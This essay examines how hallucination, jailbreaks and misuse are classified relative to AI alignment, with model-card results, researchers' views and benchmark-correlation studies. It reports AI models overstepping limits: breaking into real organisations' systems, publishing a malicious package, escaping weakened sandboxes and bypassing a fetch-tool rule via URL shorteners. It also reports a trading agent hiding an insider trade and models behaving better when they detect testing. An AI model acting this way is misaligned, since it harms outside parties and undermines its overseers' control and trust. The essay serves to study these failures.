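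The boundary can affect the verdict on a model, as with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The agentic safety chapter of the model's card reports that, when it ran as an agent without the product's safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also gave the most help with legitimate and borderline security work, so the low refusal rate may be a side effect of being less obstructive. Both results are public, but a reader who saw only the announcement would not know about the refusal rate, even though the audit is supposed to cover that behaviour.

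### Better scores and higher risk

If a model can tell it is being tested, that is probably a more serious problem than the exclusions. When researchers weakened Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals that it was being evaluated, the model behaved somewhat worse on the audit. It mainly cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying it, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The audit already counts these failures, but counting them doesn't help much if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

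Leike's colleagues found that a set of Opus 4.5's training data had made the model more aware of tests. After they removed it, the model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the progress made in 2025. He said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

There is also little outside checking of alignment scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said it had not tried to assess whether the model had "particular alignment properties". A company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model and that the model is its best aligned, but tests like METR's don't support the alignment claim.

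Anthropic also uses a narrower sense of alignment when it estimates the risk of a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a separate threat from the model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) keeps this division and raises Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

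This is close to what happened to the invented chatbot. Between July and September the broad score reached new highs, while the narrow judgement got worse. The resemblance isn't exact, because Anthropic attributed the worse judgement to greater uncertainty and had not measured more bad behaviour. In April, Anthropic had similarly described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves (*Section 4a*).

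Anthropic does not appear to have believed its scores meant that alignment was nearly solved. At the end of November, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, partly to raise its alignment standards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said this was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.

### Optimists who leave more out

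Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, goes further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argued that *intent* alignment is basically happening. He wrote that as developers apply more reinforcement learning, models mostly get better at following developers' intentions, which usually include users' intentions.

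Garriga-Alonso reclassifies some of the awkward evidence. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a ChatGPT-powered trading agent received an inside tip about a merger and heard from another trader that everyone was counting on the agent. It bought the shares and hid the reason. Many people cite this as a case of a model deceiving its users, but Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent inferred that its users wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. He points out that the agent almost never made such trades when the instructions strongly discouraged them, and almost always did when the instructions encouraged them. That is a good argument that the agent was trying to please, but few developers want a model that acts like an employee who commits a crime on a hint.

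He thinks jailbreaks confuse a model about how to balance helpfulness against harm and "don't turn it evil". He expected them to fade as models became more capable, but then reported research by FAR.AI that didn't support this. Larger models weren't consistently more robust without safety training. They did learn more from each safety training example, but attackers still gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. He called the result "basically a wash", though the research suggested that defenders might have the advantage in the long run.

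He set misuse aside because he thought it wasn't so bad. In his view, companies could secure their servers with existing tools, and language models didn't yet help bioterrorists much. The second point is already dated, because in September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This doesn't refute his claim about intent, but a reader who takes "alignment is happening" to mean "the models are safe" would be more badly misled now than when he wrote it.

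He did include dishonesty, citing an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who used a lie-detecting probe as part of the training reward and cut the rate of lies from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that it worked so easily, and he admitted he wasn't fully convinced of his own thesis.

Pope and Belrose's estimate depends on an exclusion more directly. In the essay that called jailbreaks a method of control, they put the chance of doom from AI at about 1%. Belrose later explained that the figure "excludes misuse-flavored failure modes". She was fairly relaxed about those as well, because decent people have mostly kept dangerous ones in check and she expected defence to have a slight edge over attack, but she called the evidence mixed. We can't tell from this what their total would have been. Another optimist in the same discussion estimated about 5% when he was thinking only of extinction, and more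 like 20% when he included outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. Most of the rest of his worry was about governance. A low estimate for alignment can be a fair answer to a narrow question, but it gets quoted without mention of what the question left out.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is optimistic about alignment but excludes less from it, counting jailbreaks and the dishonest kind of hallucination as alignment problems. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developer's specification. He added that adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) aren't fully solved, and that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. In the discussion that followed,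 he described a model that sounds confident when it isn't as "somewhat misaligned". He treats misuse separately because, in his view, bad people can use a model that follows instructions, and he thinks society is badly unprepared for that.

Critics of Barak's post mostly made a different objection, that companies train away whatever misalignment they can see, so models will look better aligned every year whether or not they are. Barak replied that the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited because monitoring isn't useless.

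### People who think alignment is hard leave them out too

Several people who think alignment is very hard insist on excluding these failures. They would have reason to oppose the exclusion if it were mainly a way to declare alignment solved.

In December 2022 Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He wanted to keep alignment separate from the behavior of current products, partly because of the worry, quoted earlier, that the term would come to mean making chatbots inoffensive. He did not object to testing alignment techniques on those products. He thought such tests could motivate and ground research that might one day help prevent an AI takeover.

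Casper agreed with most of this but objected to the emphasis. He gave three reasons for people worried about existential risk to work on ordinary AI problems. The harms matter in themselves. The work teaches lessons, since a recommender system that serves people well has to separate what they want from what they seem to want, and a safe self-driving car has to handle unfamiliar situations. The work also wins allies, and he thought that dismissing near-term problems had already done more to turn people against alignment than inoffensive chatbots were likely to. One reader argued instead that existential-risk researchers would do better to keep their distance from critics whom AI developers find annoying. They disagreed about tactics, and neither argued that alignment was nearly solved.

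Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work for weaknesses, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* first for his colleagues and then for the public. He thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". If the only task were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would expect to succeed. He names two reasons why it may be harder than that:

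- People will have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. At present a person can read a transcript and see whether the model did wrong. With a much more capable model, a person may not understand what it did, and then nobody has a right answer to train against.
- A model can behave well for the wrong reasons. It may act as its developers want only so that they will leave its goals alone, and stop when the situation changes. The cases found so far were easy to spot, because the models wrote their reasoning down.

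Two years earlier he had given odds for three ways the second problem could become catastrophic. Pre-training alone might produce a misaligned model (5–10%), reinforcement learning might bring out a bad character the model had learned from its text (10–15%), or training on long real-world tasks might create a system that pursues its own goals (20–25%). He has since cut the first to 1–5%. He still considers the third the most worrying, and thinks developers have hardly begun the kind of training that would cause it.

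Hallucination, jailbreaks and misuse aren't among those reasons, but one of his proposals bears on hallucination. He wants developers to train models to report their own intentions and "latent knowledge" truthfully, which is close to asking for a Gemma that answers "Volvo Buses" when its activations favour "Volvo Buses". Ordinary factual questions are an easy place to practise this because we can look up the answers.

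Leike agrees with him about where the difficulty lies, and says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models do. He says his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing difficult tasks whose results are a matter of judgement. He hopes to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and trustworthy enough to do the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that many methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

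| Who | Jailbreaks | Misuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Mostly measured elsewhere | Counted in the audit | Solvable, and unsolved for superhuman systems |
| Garriga-Alonso | Confusion in the model | Set aside as less serious | Intent alignment is basically happening |
| Pope and Belrose | A method of control | Left out of the 1% | AI is easy to control |
| Barak | An unsolved part of alignment | Mostly a matter for society | Improving, but too slowly |
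| Hubinger | Not a reason for the difficulty | Not a reason for the difficulty | Hard, with the worst still to come |

The writers who exclude more problems from alignment don't consistently think it is closer to solved. Hubinger excludes as much as Garriga-Alonso but is far more worried, while Barak counts more problems than either and his level of worry is between theirs. Their views differ because they disagree about whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much stronger ones.

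Counting the three failures as alignment problems could make alignment look closer to solved than excluding them does. They are visible, developers have commercial reasons to reduce them, and some of the rates have fallen a long way. A company that counted those reductions as alignment progress could present an impressive chart without having learned anything about overseeing a system smarter than its staff. Christiano was worried about this kind of success.

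### Misconfigured tests or misbehaving models?

Events in the summer of 2026 again made the boundary harder to maintain. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Mythos 5 had also released a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

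A company that wanted to protect its alignment record could easily attribute these incidents to its engineers' mistakes. On that account, the tests asked the model to hack, somebody left a way out of the test environment, and the model took the real systems it reached to be part of the exercise. On the other account, the fault lies in the model, because a careful human tester who found herself inside a stranger's server would stop. A model that carries on has either failed to notice that it left the test or noticed and continued regardless.

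Anthropic counted recent cybersecurity incidents as an alignment matter. Its research page *Alignment* lists "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" among the alignment team's publications, and the incidents were the reason for the change from "very low" to "low" in the September card.

Later tests give some evidence about which account is right. As Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could only be solved by getting out. The figures are the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

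| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

All five models ran in poorly sealed sandboxes, but their escape rates differed about twelvefold. Configuration can't explain that difference, so the models' conduct matters. Configuration matters too, because no model would have escaped a properly sealed sandbox.

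The test also measures a conflict that may have been present in the summer's incidents. A model that stays inside usually fails the task, so it may go outside more because it is eager to finish than because it wants to escape. That makes going outside similar to falsely reporting that work is done, and it is still a failure to do what the developer wants.

In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic found that they had had minimal effect, and judged them much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the earlier incidents. It gave few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses in other people's systems. Each kind of action can be told as a story about a weak barrier or about the model:

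| What Claude did | The weak barrier | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | The flaw was there for anyone to use | It used a flaw without permission |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | It had access to the live site | It acted when it should have held back |
| Got at data behind a token or a fee | The restriction could be evaded | It treated a restriction as an obstacle |
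| Used URL-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool | The limits didn't cover shortened links | It found a way past its own developer's rule |

The last case is the clearest alignment problem of the four, because no attacker was involved, no user wanted harm, and the model evidently had the skill. It is also the least dramatic, which may be why it is useful. A model that works around a limit isn't doing what the people who set the limit wanted, whether or not it has a hidden plan.

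Anthropic has since broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include scenarios modelled on real incidents. The newest card also has a section, listed as 6.4.9 in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 did in a misconfigured test. Chapter 6 held the alignment assessment in the Opus 4.5 card, so Anthropic now seems to treat this failure as an alignment problem.

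Mythos 5.2's low figure still warrants some caution. Help Net Security reports that it and Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic said this makes it harder to predict what they will do in real use.

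## What each placement did to research

Moving a failure to another category may change who works on it and how. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time writer on AI risk, raised this in 2018 in the discussion under Christiano's post on the narrow definition of alignment. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had praised the definition for splitting the problem into motivation and competence. Dai agreed that the split could make a large problem easier to handle, but objected that it moved problems he thought urgent into the competence half, "with the implicit or explicit implication that they are not as important". He meant helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by AI systems. He said that using the definition felt like accepting Christiano's ranking of the problems, even when everybody knew which definition was in use.

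Christiano partly conceded this, writing that it was bad to "use a definitional move to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research" and that he shouldn't have given lesser urgency as a reason for preferring the narrow sense. He kept the definition because he thought the problems were different in kind, and he wanted people to be able to discuss them separately and compare their importance.

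Neither of them was talking about invented citations or bomb instructions, but Dai's objection implies that people who care about alignment will neglect those failures too if the word stops covering them. Documenting what researchers did about hallucination, jailbreaks and misuse is fairly easy, but showing that they did it because of how these problems were classified is much harder.

### Fewer errors or more honesty

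Researchers who treat hallucination as a capability problem try to reduce the number of wrong answers by giving models search tools, training them to match their confidence to their accuracy, and proposing new scoring rules for benchmarks. A smaller group uses probes to study what information a model contains when it answers wrongly.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough idea of how small that group is. To compile it, Arb Research went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and sorted about 800 links by research agenda. The review lists nine outputs on extracting latent knowledge and 11 on detecting lies and deception, together about 2.5% of the links. It lists 44 on sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for unfamiliar names.

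The survey has no heading for hallucination. Work done in 2025 to make a chatbot's answers more accurate would appear only if it also belonged under another heading, such as honesty tests. So Arb Research seems to have treated hallucination as outside its subject, although it may simply have expected the companies that sell chatbots to deal with it.

The counts are approximate. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says the review mostly captures work that is easy to publish. A reader whose group appeared in it complained that the links to the group's three listed outputs worked but the titles looked invented by a language model. In reply to another reader, the compilers said they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models.

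### The contest over jailbreaks

The survey's largest category, with 57 outputs, is attacks on current models to see what they do. Not all of these are jailbreaks, but jailbreaks had become such a popular subject by 2025 that Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, wrote a post called *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He complained that the field had come to resemble ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for years for slightly higher scores. A typical paper took a known weakness, varied the attack a little and reported a success rate a few points higher. Rando thought such papers revealed nothing new about why models fail. As evidence, he pointed out that researchers still tested defences with an early automated attack and ignored its marginally better successors.

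Rando compared this with research on buffer overflows, a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. After the first well-known article on the technique, the important papers introduced new ways to exploit the flaw or new defences against it. Security researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers on further examples. Rando wanted the same standard for jailbreaks. A paper should break a defence that its makers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of system. Defeating a patch with a small change to the old attack contributes little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

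The version of the post in ICLR Blogposts, published by a machine-learning conference, includes replies Rando had collected. Some colleagues argued that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough, and he largely agreed. Others thought systems were becoming more robust. He accepted that, but attributed most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to measure progress on the underlying problem.

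Rando's argument suggests that the contest for higher scores did not come from calling jailbreaks a security problem. He calls refusal a security feature and criticises the papers for falling short of what security researchers expect of one another. Competing for a higher score on a shared test is a habit of machine learning. He also thought jailbreaks helped to test the broader question of how well developers can make models behave as they want, which few researchers would call only a security question.

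Companies meanwhile built teams to work on defences. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 100 full-time people worked on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors. It describes their strategy as putting hardened layers "on top of an unsafe model", which allows the model itself to stay unsafe. But not everyone involved had left alignment research. Jan Leike, for example, co-wrote the Constitutional Classifiers paper.

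### Misuse and the security institutes

The misuse work that followed was mostly testing and monitoring. Arb Research deliberately left misuse and policy out of its survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, so the survey can't show how much work people did on misuse. It still includes six papers that test whether models have knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction, and its safeguards entry includes an Anthropic method for monitoring how people use models that operate computers.

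In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which later examined Fable 5's safeguards.

The institute's new name and stated change of focus are good evidence of what ministers wanted the public to think it was for, but weaker evidence of what it researched. After the change, AISI timed how long its experts took to break companies' safeguards, which fits the new name. It also set up a fund for alignment research in July 2025, and in 2026 it reported on attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulations without being asked or authorized to. AISI would have had little reason to do either if it had taken "security"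 to exclude misalignment.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Rather than argue about definitions, researchers can ask whether a failure shrinks as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked this about a large set of safety benchmarks, a year before Ren's work on the MASK honesty test. By safetywashing they meant presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

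1. Run a set of models on ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and put the scores in a table *B* with one row per model and one column per test. Rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the single weighted combination of the columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component, PC₁. Each model's capability score is its row of the table multiplied by those weights, *B* · PC₁. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation across the tests.
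3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate how well the two rankings agree (Spearman's correlation).

The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, it is 90%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

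| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration by Brier score | Its confidence fits its accuracy, and it is accurate | 95.5% |
| Calibration by root-mean-square error | Its confidence fits its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Three older robustness tests | It understands sentences designed to mislead it | 45.8% to 81.5% |
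| Three sets of jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests under attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Three tests of hazardous knowledge | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | −87.5% to −81.1% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |

For the two calibration rows, Ren and colleagues compared the models' calibration with their accuracy on a general-knowledge test instead of with the capability score.

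The two measures of calibration give opposite results because the Brier score has two parts. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, then

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and a lower score is better. The first part is the calibration error. The second is small for any model that is nearly always right. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is 0 for each, but the second part is 0.0475 for the accurate model and 0.24 for the other. Someone who used the Brier score to measure calibration would wrongly conclude that the accurate model was about five times better calibrated. A company that had only trained a larger model could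 therefore report the lower score as progress in honesty.

Ren and colleagues gave one example of a developer making this kind of mistake. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes some questions whose answers are clear from the text, which its makers added for comparison. Google DeepMind reported scores on those questions as a safety result, though they mostly reflect capability (76.8%).

These figures support parts of each placement. More capable models were better at avoiding popular misconceptions, as the competence account of hallucination predicts, but hardly better at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct. They were no better at resisting jailbreaks and, if anything, slightly worse. They also had more knowledge that would help a criminal, so ordinary progress makes misuse a bigger problem.

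The MT-Bench result is awkward for the broad sense of alignment. The main evidence for InstructGPT was that people preferred its answers, and on MT-Bench such preference is largely a sign of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that "alignment" as usually measured isn't distinct from capability, and that theoretical arguments about alignment had misled safety researchers. They recommended that researchers report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability and avoid problems that larger models will solve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the paper, summarizes this advice as working on problems "that aren't solved with scale".

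The advice goes further than the evidence in some respects. A correlation between two scores doesn't show why they rise together. A developer with more money can buy both more computing power and more careful safety training, and its models would then do better on both kinds of test. The 26 models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. Ren and colleagues themselves warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

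Comparing different models also can't show how a method affects a single model. Li and colleagues raised Alpaca's TruthfulQA score by shifting its activations. So a benchmark's scores can track capability closely across 26 models and still reflect an improvement that has little to do with knowledge. Ren and colleagues knew researchers could avoid the problem by holding the model fixed, but thought people would soon ignore such a rule once a benchmark became popular.

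### Later checks

Several groups have since looked for the same pattern in newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when the researchers split the models into those released before and after October 2024.

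Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflected capability. Desai and colleagues also found that how similarly two benchmarks ranked models depended more on whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, than on whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Shared format was about twice as strong a predictor. None of the study's seven safety categories was truthfulness, so it can't confirm the TruthfulQA result.

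The jailbreak result has held up only in part. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports a correlation of 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks in 21 models from 2024 and 2025. In 41 models the correlation was 0.34, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.60. So the slight disadvantage that more capable models had in 2024 has gone, and they may now have a slight advantage. Capability still explains little of the difference between models. Among models of similar capability, some companies' models were much more resistant than others', which fits AISI's results.

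Wang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust small studies of this kind. They had found a strong trade-off between two tests of agents' safety across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). About a quarter of random groups of seven models showed a strong correlation, either positive or negative.

Two other results suggest that benchmarks that don't track capability don't all measure the same property. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed Ren's data to see whether the benchmarks that didn't track capability agreed with one another. Many barely did, although the three jailbreak tests agreed among themselves. Researchers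 who stopped working on hallucination to focus on "the problems that scale won't solve" would therefore still have to choose among several unrelated problems.

### Counting the people

If the categories had redirected researchers, headcounts should reflect it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, up from 100. It puts jailbreaks in a miscellaneous category with other empirical work and has no category for hallucination. It lists five groups under "AI security", which employ 21 people in total.

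These numbers depend heavily on what each analyst counts as safety work. The analysis credits Anthropic with 40 people, all under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The Constitutional Classifiers paper alone has 43 authors, although some weren't at Anthropic and few can have worked on nothing else. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" worked on adjusting models' outputs in training, most of them in the companies' post-training teams. Together with the 100 or more people on safeguards, that is about as many as the other analysis found in the whole field.

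Estimates of the field's size differ mainly over whether improving a commercial chatbot's behaviour counts as alignment. Including that work gives a field of well over 1,000 people, while excluding it might leave a few hundred. Anyone using either figure to claim that a problem is neglected needs to know who counted and what they left out. In the growth analysis, the figure for each organisation is a self-described intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications. A reader noticed that each new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current estimate might be 50% to 100% too low.

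Counting papers understates the work on defence. Arb Research found 57 outputs on attacking models and six on safeguards, although more than 100 people were working on defence. Engineers who build filters for a product have less reason to publish than academics who break them.

There is less evidence about funding. Ren and colleagues thought, without giving examples, that some researchers described ordinary capability work as safety to please funders, which would mean that labels affect funding. But calling jailbreaks a security problem didn't stop Open Philanthropy, a major safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, from including them in its early 2025 call for proposals on technical safety research.

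### Would the work have happened anyway?

A company can lose customers if its chatbot invents court cases or its assistant forwards private e-mail to strangers, so companies would have paid for search tools, classifiers and defences against prompt injection whatever anyone called these failures. The growth of this work after researchers reclassified the failures is therefore almost no evidence of what effect the categories had. Casper's argument that work on ordinary failures also teaches lessons for alignment doesn't depend on the categories either.

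Several kinds of evidence could show that a label mattered:

- **A change of category without a change of product.** One candidate is Anthropic's transfer of its hallucination tests to its alignment assessment. If the company's work on honesty changed at that point, and similar work at OpenAI didn't, the move might be the reason. In practice a new model arrived at the same time, which makes the comparison much weaker.
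- **Funders' decisions.** A funder could send reviewers the same proposal under two descriptions, one calling it alignment and the other reliability, and compare the scores. Records of proposals that funders rejected as "capabilities work" would also help.
- **Researchers' choices.** If people left hallucination for other topics after reading that scale would solve it, a survey of them could find out.

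Commercial demand is also weaker for some questions than others, and the alignment label can matter more where demand is weak. A customer who wants right answers can buy search, and gains little from learning that a model's activations favoured the right answer. People who study latent knowledge mostly do so because they want to be able to tell when a more capable system is hiding something, which is an alignment reason. Similarly, a company can sell a product protected by a good classifier without knowing why refusal training fails. If researchers stopped thinking of hallucination and jailbreaks as alignment problems, they would be most likely to drop work on latent knowledge and on why refusal training fails.

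The small number of papers on latent knowledge fits that account. It also fits the simpler explanation that the problem is hard and few people have access to the activations of the best models.

The problems Dai worried about in 2018 have even less commercial support. None of the headings in Arb Research's survey covers helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation, although some work on manipulation may appear under capability tests. This fits his prediction, but both problems are hard to turn into a paper, and few people might have worked on them whatever they were called.
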